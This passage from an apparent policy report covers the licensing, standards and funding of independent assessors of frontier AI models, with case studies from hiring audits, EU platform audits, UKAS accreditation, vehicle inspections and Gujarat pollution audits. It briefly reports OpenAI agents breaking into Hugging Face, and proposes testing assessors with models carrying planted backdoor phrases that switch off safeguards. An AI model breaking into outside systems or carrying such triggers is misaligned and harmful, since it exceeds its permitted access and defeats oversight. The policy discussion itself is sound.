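| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given work on protecting trade secrets and standardising methods |
| AAL-3 | Several years, ongoing | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments begin soon |
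| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

Brundage and colleagues are very uncertain about the costs. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Developers have since moved closer to granting the access AAL-2 needs. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" privileges, according to Kalkar and colleagues, who also report tension over publishing the findings and too little time for the evaluations. Time may be the harder constraint, because if a developer releases a model every three months, a four-month assessment will finish after the next model is out.

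### Conditions for a useful assessment

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk or protect AI companies more than people. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) treats the design of the whole system as the difficult part. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote it, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). In Larch's case, Tern's finding would matter only if Larch had to fix the filter or delay the release.

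Bogen was also among more than 100 signatories of a September 2026 letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for the following:

- Evaluators are independent of the company, control what they write, and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Each company uses several evaluation organisations with different expertise and lets them report their disagreements.
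- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to limited and timely redaction, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- The company can't punish them for unwelcome findings by suing them or cutting off their funding.
- They get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, with exceptions for customers' data.

A law could turn most of these into contract terms fairly quickly. They would make a finding more believable, but an assessor who met all of them would still need to know what result counts as a pass.

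### Standards an assessor could use today

The best-established standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Certification firms already audit against it, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The standard includes no test for dangerous capabilities and sets no limit on catastrophic risk. A company sets its own risk criteria, so Larch could hold a valid certificate while its filter had the weakness that Tern found.

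AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is newer and closer to frontier work. It sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, requiring evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest and barring payment that depends on the result. The evaluation groups METR, Transluce and SecureBio are early adopters. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Even if those gaps were closed, AEF-1 would regulate how evaluators work without defining what counts as passing.

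Government guidance is also general. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed a draft standard for testing AI but doesn't expect it to prescribe particular methods, because they are changing too fast. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, has issued best-practice guidance for evaluators. The EU's code of practice comes closer to an adequacy standard, since it makes developers justify accepting a risk, but each developer still defines its own acceptable level of risk.

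More detailed standards would risk narrowing what assessors look at. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 assurance professionals and experts. Some wanted standards to make the work consistent, while others found that standards have this narrowing effect in practice. *Going pro?* recommends broad standards supplemented by specific ones for particular systems and uses. For frontier AI, that could mean a stable standard for access and reporting, with a separate list of tests and limits that experts revise every few months.

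Developers may end up deciding what assessors check. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September 2026 leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modeled it on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Developers know the most about their models, but they would also be choosing the standard they have to pass.

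### New York City's hiring audits

Requiring audits before settling the details can delay enforcement, as it did with New York City's Local Law 144. The law, enacted in December 2021, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but the city was still rewriting its rules and postponed enforcement first to April and then to 5 July 2023.

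The final rules for Local Law 144 require auditors to calculate impact ratios. If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. However, the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although other discrimination law may apply.

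The rules also cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that student investigators checked 391 employers' websites and found audit reports from 18, or just under 5%. This doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because those with no report may have had no covered tool, or may have decided that theirs didn't count.

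Enforcement didn't clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know what software rejected them.

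An AI law could repeat both mistakes. If developers decide which of their models count as frontier models, some will leave models out. If the law requires a report without setting a limit, a developer can comply by filing a bad report.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act was backed by a much stronger regulator. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an annual independent audit. The European Commission named the first 19 services on 25 April 2023, and their duties began that August. The Commission adopted detailed rules for the audits in October and published them in February 2024, about halfway through the first audit year.

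Companies published the first audit reports under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act in late November 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the auditing, with EY auditing Google and Meta, and KPMG auditing TikTok. X used FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's operator used Holistic AI, a specialist firm. The audits were ready by the first deadline largely because firms with thousands of auditors already existed.

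The firms still had to decide what compliance meant. The Act requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" way and to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, but it doesn't quantify those terms. Under the Commission's audit rules, each platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor may question these benchmarks, but they are the natural starting point when no outside benchmark exists. An audit that relies on them is close to a compliance audit, even where the law requires the auditor to judge adequacy.

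Auditors reached negative conclusions on some duties, and a platform that gets recommendations has a month to explain in writing what it will do about them. But the Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, and against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta by May 2024, months before the first audits were public.

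## Accrediting and licensing assessors

Once a standard exists, somebody has to decide which organisations are fit to apply it. Accreditation bodies have long made that decision about testing laboratories and certification firms, and a new licensing office for AI assessors could copy much of what they do. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is Britain's only national accreditor, and its *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021) sets out the whole procedure, from application to withdrawal of accreditation.

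### Approval step by step

Suppose Tern, the imaginary assessor, wants to certify companies' AI management systems. It sends UKAS an application form, a signed agreement, proof that it is a legal entity, and documents describing how it works. It also pays a fee, and UKAS doesn't start until the money arrives. Tern has to name the kinds of work it wants approval for, because accreditation covers a defined scope.

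UKAS then reviews the documents, which include Tern's criteria for competent staff, its training records and its arrangements for staying impartial. It picks a team and tells Tern who is on it, so Tern can object to anyone with a conflict of interest. Tern may ask for an informal visit first, which normally takes one to four person-days, according to UKAS's *Pre-assessment*. The visitors can point out gaps but can't advise Tern on filling them, because UKAS would then be judging its own advice.

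During the office visit, the team interviews managers and staff and reviews Tern's records. UKAS must also watch Tern carry out at least two audits, including a stage-one audit, which establishes whether the client is ready, and a stage-two audit, which is the full examination. UKAS chooses them from a list of Tern's upcoming jobs, so Tern can't put forward only its best people. The observers take no part in the audits. If Tern's auditors miss a fault, the observers tell them afterwards, away from the client, unless the fault puts someone in immediate danger.

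Watching an assessor work is probably the most informative step, because a firm can write an excellent manual without being able to follow it. It is also the hardest step to copy for frontier AI. If the law allows only licensed assessors to carry out official assessments, an applicant has none to show. In such cases, UKAS can use other tests first and watch a real job at the first opportunity after approval. For frontier AI, this would make a developer's first official assessment a test of the assessor too. A licensing office could reduce this problem by watching the voluntary assessments that some evaluators already carry out.

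The team that assessed Tern makes a recommendation, and a UKAS employee who took no part in the assessment decides. Tern has up to three months to correct any faults and send evidence, and UKAS then publishes the exact scope of the approval.

UKAS returns about six months later and every year after that, and it reassesses the firm in the fourth year. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States uses a five-year cycle with annual office visits and observed audits. If Tern fails to meet the requirements, UKAS can suspend all or part of its accreditation, normally for no more than three months, or withdraw it. Tern would have to tell its customers, and UKAS could make the firm recall certificates. Only a successful appeal reverses a withdrawal.

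### The ISO standards behind the procedure

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the rules that accreditors and assessors follow:

- **ISO/IEC 17011** applies to accreditors. They must be impartial, use competent assessors, give no consultancy to the bodies they accredit, and have someone outside the assessment team make each decision.
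- **ISO/IEC 17020** applies to inspection bodies, which examine a particular product, process or installation and often rely on professional judgement. It requires competent inspectors, consistent methods and a declared type of independence.
- **ISO/IEC 17021-1** applies to firms that certify management systems. They must take legal responsibility for their certificates, control conflicts of interest, protect confidential information and be able to cover their liabilities.
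- **ISO/IEC 17065** applies to firms that certify products, processes and services. They must evaluate each one against specified requirements, and someone who didn't do the evaluation must decide whether to certify it.
- **ISO/IEC 42006**, released in July 2025, adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for firms that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001.

The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditor of certification bodies, reproduces many of the new AI requirements. Each auditor needs university-level education or training, at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's experience with AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and a record of earlier audits. An audit can't go ahead if the client withholds confidential material that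 is essential to it.

Those rules suit an audit of a company's policies and procedures, but a year of work with AI would rarely prepare someone to find a weakness in a frontier model's safeguards.

Two of the rules in ISO/IEC 42006 would also conflict with the FRONTIER Act. The standard bars certifiers from recommending specific solutions to their clients, but under the bill IVOs are expected to prescribe fixes. Tern's instruction that Larch suspend accounts after five blocked requests is such a fix, and the standard would forbid it. The standard also bans outsourcing, while the bill lets IVOs use subcontractors, which a small assessor with no biologists would need.

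An adequacy assessment is more like inspection, because the assessor judges a specific system against a general requirement. Officials writing rules for IVOs would do better to start from ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, and to use ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, for the technical tests.

### Four ways to approve assessors

A **government licence**, the design in the FRONTIER Act, has officials write the entry test and decide who passes. They can make the licence compulsory, use classified information in the test and revoke the licence. But the government needs its own experts, and a political appointee could favour friendly firms.

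A government could instead **delegate to an established accreditor**, such as UKAS in Britain or, in the United States, ANAB or A2LA, which accredits laboratories and inspection bodies. These organisations already have procedures, trained staff and income from applicants' fees. When a group of British regulators interviewed assurance providers for DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), some experts advised building on existing accreditors rather than creating new ones for AI.

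Even an established accreditor needs time to learn a new subject. ISO and the IEC published the AI management standard in December 2023. In July 2024, BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024) reported that six firms had applied to join UKAS's pilot and that UKAS was still writing the competence criteria for its own assessors. In November 2025, 23 months after the standard was published, BSI, the British standards and certification company, announced that it was the first body UKAS had accredited to certify against it (ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, 2025).

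Other accreditors started sooner. ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. IAF (2025), the accreditors' international association, reported that Canada's accreditor approved its first certifier against a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 and then began moving that certifier to the final text. A frontier licensing office could also license assessors against a draft standard, if it told applicants that they would have to meet the final one.

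An **open registry**, such as California's, is the cheapest design. It shows officials who is in the market, but it doesn't help a developer tell a competent assessor from a poor one.

**Certification of individuals** tests people instead of firms. TRECCERT, a certification company, has announced ANAB accreditation of its certificates for lead auditors of AI management systems. Personal certificates are useful where skilled people are scarce and often change employers. However, they don't cover a firm's independence or security, so certified auditors could work for a firm that a developer partly owns, or one that keeps its reports on a poorly protected server.

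The best arrangement for frontier AI is probably a government licence for assessors, with the vetting split between two bodies. An established accreditor would check the applicant's management, finances and procedures, and government specialists would test whether its staff can evaluate frontier models. Britain already does something similar for the private bodies that check products under its safety laws. UKAS assesses them and reports the outcome to the responsible authority.

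### Britain's three quality models

The British government considered how to raise the quality of private AI assessors in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, of which third-party assessors were a small part, and compared three models:

- Professionalisation would certify or register individuals who have the right skills.
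- Process certification would give a quality mark to a method, such as a particular way of auditing for bias.
- Accreditation would have UKAS examine the firms.

The government prefers professionalisation for now, mainly because the other two models depend on technical standards that are still few and new. It also thinks that assessors' services vary too much to fit one set of requirements. Certifying a method could imply a consensus that doesn't exist, and would make the method harder to update. Certification can also be slow. The roadmap cites a survey on a certification scheme for security products, in which approval took six months to a year on average.

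The government concedes that professionalisation has a similar weakness, because the training and qualifications it relies on barely exist. It thinks a regulated professional body would be premature.

The government launched a consortium to start this work in June 2026, nine months after publishing the roadmap. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the members. The consortium has one year to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need.

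According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), this work was under way by September 2026, but there was still no professional body. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to help make assessors' results comparable. The government had planned to open an £11 million fund for new assurance methods in spring 2026, but the fund was apparently still about to open.

Accreditation, which the government had judged premature, has moved faster. Since the roadmap came out, UKAS has accredited BSI and a second British certifier, ISOQAR, whose approval Manufacturing Chemist (2026) reported in March. UKAS has also ended its pilot and now handles applications routinely, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. These approvals cover only management systems, but they show that a narrow scheme can start while a profession is still writing its code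 of ethics.

The government's reasoning applies only partly to frontier AI, because the roadmap covers everything from hiring software to medical tools. Frontier assessors would serve a handful of developers and focus on a few kinds of risk, so the variety of services matters less, though the lack of standards matters just as much.

### What frontier AI adds to the entry test

A frontier assessor needs people who can get dangerous behaviour out of the strongest models. A practical test would be better evidence of that skill than certificates and years of experience, which are weak evidence. UKAS checks some calibration laboratories with measurement audits, in which a laboratory measures an object whose true value UKAS already knows. Similarly, a licensing office could have its own engineers plant faults in a model, such as a phrase that switches off the safeguards, and ask applicants to find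 them. If Tern found eight of ten faults and another applicant found two, the office would learn more than it could from their CVs. The office would have to build new test models regularly, since applicants would soon learn where the old faults were.

Requirements for assessors should also cover their own security. A model could be stolen from an assessor with deep access to it, and the assessor's notes may contain working methods for getting past the model's safeguards. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier and its client to agree on how to protect secrets, but a frontier assessor may face attackers working for a foreign government. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require an applicant's plan to cover the applicant's own security, though the licensing rules could add this.

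The assessor can also avoid holding the most valuable secrets, the model weights, by working only in secure enclaves. These are protected computing environments where an outsider can test a model without taking a copy of it. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted them. The assessor would still have to protect its findings.

Financial independence is difficult because the people who know frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects the FRONTIER Act to attract former engineers from major AI companies, along with insurance veterans and experts from AI safety institutes. Some of those engineers will still own shares in their old employers. They would have a reason to assess those companies leniently and competitors harshly, so barring them from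 assessing their old employers isn't enough.

The bill would require independence from the AI industry as a whole, with reports on an IVO's funding and checks on its staff and leaders. The simplest rule would bar anyone who holds shares in any frontier developer from working on an assessment. This would exclude some good people, because shares in a private company can be hard to sell. A ban on everyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude far more. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises a two-year gap between advising a client and helping to audit it, and a similar gap could apply before former employees assess their old employer.

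### High and low bars when few firms apply

Suppose ten organisations apply for a licence, and only three could do the work well. A strict test passes half of the good applicants and 5% of the poor ones, so on average it licenses 1.5 good assessors and 0.35 poor ones. If the results are independent, there is a one-in-eight chance (0.5³) that no good applicant passes. A lenient test passes 95% of the good applicants and half of the poor ones. On average it licenses 2.85 good assessors and 3.5 poor ones, so more than half of those licensed are poor.

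A strict licensing test leaves developers waiting for one or two overworked assessors, which can charge high prices and are hard to suspend because nobody could replace them. A lenient test produces plenty of assessors, but developers who choose their own may pick poor ones because those find fewer problems, and the public would see a government licence whichever they chose. A lenient test is also hard to tighten later because existing licence-holders will object.

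Some requirements keep out good applicants without keeping out many bad ones. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certifier's insurance or equivalent cover to be in proportion to its clients' turnover. If an AI licensing office copied that rule, a small non-profit with excellent scientists might be unable to afford the cover needed to assess a client with revenue of more than $5 billion. The FRONTIER Act requires every part of an applicant's plan to be adequate to "ensure" acceptable risk, and an honest assessor might admit that no plan can do that.

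A better test would reduce both kinds of error, and so would narrower licences. The British regulators' interviews suggested that small assurance firms may lack staff while large ones may lack specialised expertise. UKAS can approve an applicant for part of the work it applied for. A licensing office could likewise approve Tern for biological risks and another firm for cybersecurity, and require a developer's assessment to cover both. The standard for each subject could then stay high without requiring any one firm to master them all. Somebody would still have to combine the findings and check for risks that neither firm had covered.

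### Whether the approving office has staff and money

One line in the FRONTIER Act's definitions creates the office of the Under Secretary who would license IVOs. The bill doesn't set up an organisation to support this official, authorise money for one or allow higher pay for technical experts, and it gives only narrow powers to charge fees. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, whereas the President appoints the department's other under secretaries with the Senate's consent. Skipping Senate confirmation would save time but remove a public check on whether the appointee was qualified.

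The 180-day deadline for the licensing rules also applies to two other sets of rules, and the Under Secretary would have to take public comments on all three. The 180 days would run even if the Secretary had not yet appointed anyone.

An earlier draft of the bill would have formally established CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, within the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. It would also have authorised $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029 and allowed higher pay for technical experts. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI.

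King, who supports the bill, comes closest to answering this criticism. He argues that CAISI can supply respected testing methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement, and that Congress should invest heavily in CAISI whether or not this bill mentions it. The Under Secretary could then draw on CAISI's expertise. But the bill does not require CAISI to help or Congress to fund it, and CAISI has lost prominent staff, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

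The office would also need its own staff to examine applicants. Suppose eight organisations applied, the number that UKAS's *Pilot accreditation update* reports for the British pilot. If two officials watched two assessments by each applicant, and each assessment took 15 working days, this would take 8 × 2 × 2 × 15 = 480 person-days. That is more than two people's full-time work for a year, not counting the time needed to read applications and build test models. Congress could easily afford such a team, but the office would need people with skills that developers and assessors also want.

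California has given its scheme to an existing agency, which avoids the delay of setting up a new one. The agency will still need people who can judge whether an applicant's tests are sound.

### A checklist for judging an application

On NABCB's form, the applicant must identify the document that meets each requirement, and the accreditor adds a verdict and comments. The checklist below combines the ISO rules with the additions for frontier AI, and an official could use it in the same way.

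| Question | Evidence to ask for | Reason to refuse or narrow the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who is legally responsible for the findings? | Registration papers and the name of the person who signs reports | Nobody has clear authority over the conclusions |
| Who owns and funds the applicant? | Owners, donors and clients, including gifts of computing or model access | A developer owns part of it or could close it by withdrawing support |
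| Do its people have ties to developers? | Signed statements about shares, past jobs and job offers | Someone on the team owns shares in a developer or would check their own earlier work |
| Can its team find dangerous faults? | Results from an unfamiliar model with planted faults | It misses serious faults; license it only for the subjects it passed |
| Can it judge adequacy? | A reasoned opinion on an invented case, such as Larch's filter | It checks only whether the developer kept its promises |
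| Does it follow its own methods? | A real assessment, chosen and watched by officials | Staff skip steps or can't explain their conclusions |
| Can it protect secrets? | An independent attempt to break into its systems | The testers get in and the applicant can't fix the weakness |
| Can it report bad news? | Contract terms and past reports with critical findings | Clients can edit or block its conclusions |
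| Are its subcontractors fit for the work? | The same evidence on skills, security and independence | A subcontractor does essential work that nobody has checked |
| Does it have enough people? | A staffing plan showing who would work for which client, and when | It has promised the same specialists to several clients at once |
| Can it keep up with new models? | A schedule for revising tests, and examples of tests it has dropped | It has no way to tell when a test is out of date |

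## Paying assessors while keeping them independent

A licence can show that an assessor is able to find faults, but the assessor also needs a reason to report them. Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer, pays Tern $3 million a year, a third of Tern's income. If Tern fails a model just before its launch, Larch can hire another assessor next year. That risk might lead even honest managers at Tern to give Larch the benefit of the doubt on a close call, or to run fewer of the tests that tend to reveal faults.

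SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, so Larch can't offer an assessor a bonus for a pass, but Larch still decides who gets the next contract.

### Competition among vehicle inspectors

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't charge more for a pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests, conducted at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010.

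Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. The garage then lost their repair business too, which can exceed $2,000 a year for one car. Pass rates were about 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles. Because only 7% of cars failed, this amounts to passing about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect was slightly larger after Bennett and colleagues allowed for each car's age, mileage and model.

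The study was observational, so garages in crowded areas might differ in other ways. But the 442 facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Among garages open to the public, those in their first year responded to competition with the largest increase in leniency. That is a bad sign for frontier AI, where nearly every licensed assessor will be new.

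In 2010 state officials also carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. A fixed fee and regular inspections apparently did not stop garages from competing on leniency while customers could choose among them. AI assessors could compete in the same way if developers choose them.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to break this link in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator.

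The rules already included safeguards. An auditor could lose its certification for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

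The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
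- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges couldn't audit these plants themselves, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

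Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly about the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the terms of the work rather than from replacing bad firms with good ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties mostly for extreme violations, so that honest reports gave only the owners of the dirtiest plants a reason to cut pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50%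 over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an auditor could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant.

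### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted the work than the researchers needed. Frontier AI might have four licensed assessors. If one has no biologists and another has a conflict of interest, only two are left for Larch. A random draw between those two would still stop Larch from picking the more lenient one, but both would expect to work for Larch again soon.

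Frontier AI assessors also need more time to learn a client's systems than someone who samples a factory's waste water. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor has to invest in understanding a client. A three-year assignment followed by a compulsory change seems about right for frontier AI. Assessors would spend too much of a shorter assignment getting started, and over a longer one they and the client would get too comfortable with each other.

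Repeat checks can be only partly applied to AI models. The colleges in Gujarat could take another sample from the same outlet with the same equipment, and a second team can likewise rerun a test on a model if the developer keeps the exact version. But no instrument measures whether the safeguards are adequate, so a bonus for accuracy could cover the tests but not the final judgement.

The small number of assessments also weakens random checks. If an assessor does four a year and each has a 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that at least one is repeated is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. Raising the chance for each assessment to 50% raises this to 94%. Repeating that many is affordable with five developers, though it would have been expensive with hundreds of factories.

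Having few assessors may help in one respect. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that this incentive hasn't kept US reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

A licensing office could immediately copy one part of the Gujarat study by comparing assessors' fees with their costs. If an assessor charges less than the computing for its reported tests would have cost, either someone else is paying or it didn't run the tests.

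### Five ways to pay

| Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Source of bias | Main practical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Fear of losing the client | None; developers can start at once |
| The developer | A public body | Weaker, if the public body also sets the fee | Needs several suitable assessors |
| All developers, through a levy | The fund or a public body | Pressure from whoever controls the fund | Needs a law to make payment compulsory |
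| Government | A government agency | Political pressure | Depends on the budget each year |
| An insurer | The insurer | Little interest in losses above the policy's limit | Nobody knows how to price the risk |

Most current proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, use the first model. Brundage and colleagues would limit the damage to independence by requiring assessors to disclose financial ties, standardising the terms of engagement so that developers can't shop for a favourable assessor, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between developers and assessors. They also call for urgent work on other payment models.

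A Federation of American Scientists proposal by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh combines pooled payment with neutral assignment. It would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee AI auditing firms, accredit them against minimum standards, provide steady funding for new ones, and assign an accredited firm to each audit. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. If Larch joined, it would have to accept the assessor the clearinghouse sent, and Tern would depend on the clearinghouse for its next job.

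Garcia and Siegel Singh turn to private auditors partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to erode the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would be federal too. An administration that wanted to help a developer could pressure the people who assign the auditors, so the assignment rules would have to leave them little discretion, for example by drawing lots among the qualified firms.

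A bigger weakness is that the fee is opt-in. A developer with something to hide can stay out, and a member that dislikes its assessor can threaten to leave and stop paying. Membership would have to be very valuable to developers, for example by being a condition of selling AI to the government. It would be simpler for Congress to require the largest developers to join.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a similar pool, an AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into, with initial money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. Starting with the developers' own industry body would be quick, because it already exists and its members can afford it. But the members shouldn't also control who gets the money, because Tern would then depend on several clients it can't risk upsetting instead of one. Anthropic's June 2026 policy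 framework also calls for pooled funding and for safeguards against shopping for assessors, according to Fathom.

Government could pay out of general taxation instead. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red teaming in *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024). Commenters on its plans complained of shortages of qualified staff, money and computing, and of auditors who could be captured by the companies that hire them. Public money solves the last problem, but an assessor could lose its funding in a budget dispute unrelated to its work. Public funding also makes taxpayers cover a cost of the developers' business, which is a good argument for a levy.

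### Computing as a form of payment

METR does not take payment from developers for independent assessments. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models.

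The credits were essential to the work. The three investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts of the agents' actions, far too much to read themselves, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. OpenAI also gave them unusually high rate limits on its models.

$400,000 would cover the full cost of some assessments at AAL-1, the most basic level. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price, but without them METR would have had to pay that price or do a smaller investigation. An assessor that takes no fees can therefore still depend on a developer's goodwill.

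Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the investigators analysed the transcripts with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Models from the same family could share blind spots, though this doesn't show that the analysis was wrong. With independent funding, the team could have compared several companies' models, provided OpenAI let the transcripts leave its systems.

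METR depends on good relationships with developers, and its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that this worry affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI had set the dates the inquiry covered and could redact non-public information, but it also invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

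A ban on fees would have changed none of this, because METR wasn't charging a fee. The law would have to require developers to provide access and computing. It could entitle every assessor to a fixed amount of computing on the developer's models, to use for any tests the assessor chose, or the levy could pay for that computing.

### What a levy might cost

Suppose a levy covers five very large developers that each release four models a year. One team of ten assesses each developer, and two more teams repeat half the assessments. Each person costs $500,000 a year, including salary, benefits and a secure office. Each assessment or repeat uses $400,000 of computing, as METR's inquiry did.

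| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 7 teams × 10 people × $500,000 | $35 million |
| Computing | (20 assessments + 10 repeats) × $400,000 | $12 million |
| Running the fund | 10% of the above | $4.7 million |
| **Total** | | **$51.7 million** |
| **Charge per developer** | $51.7 million ÷ 5 | **$10.3 million** |

The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a very large developer works out to about $3.3 billion a year, and the levy would be 0.3% of that. Doubling the cost of staff would raise the levy to $18 million. If each assessment needed ten times as much computing, which is possible for agents that work for days, the levy would be about $34 million, or 1% of the developer's AI spending.

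These figures are rough, but money would become a serious obstacle only if the assumptions were wrong by a very large factor. Finding 70 people who can do the work would be much harder than paying them.

Charging all five companies the same amount is simple but hard on the smallest. A charge based on revenue would be fairer, though one company might supply half of the fund's income. That isn't dangerous if the law sets the rate and the company can't withhold payment, but in a voluntary fund it would give that company a great deal of influence over every company's assessor.

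### Making insurers pay

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, makes the most direct case against letting developers choose their assessors. It argues that a licensed assessor whom the developer selects and pays has a financial incentive that can conflict with high safety standards. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a developer's safety has to pay for the resulting damage out of its own capital, so it has a reason to examine the developer carefully. The assessor would then work for the insurer, which wants to know about any faults.

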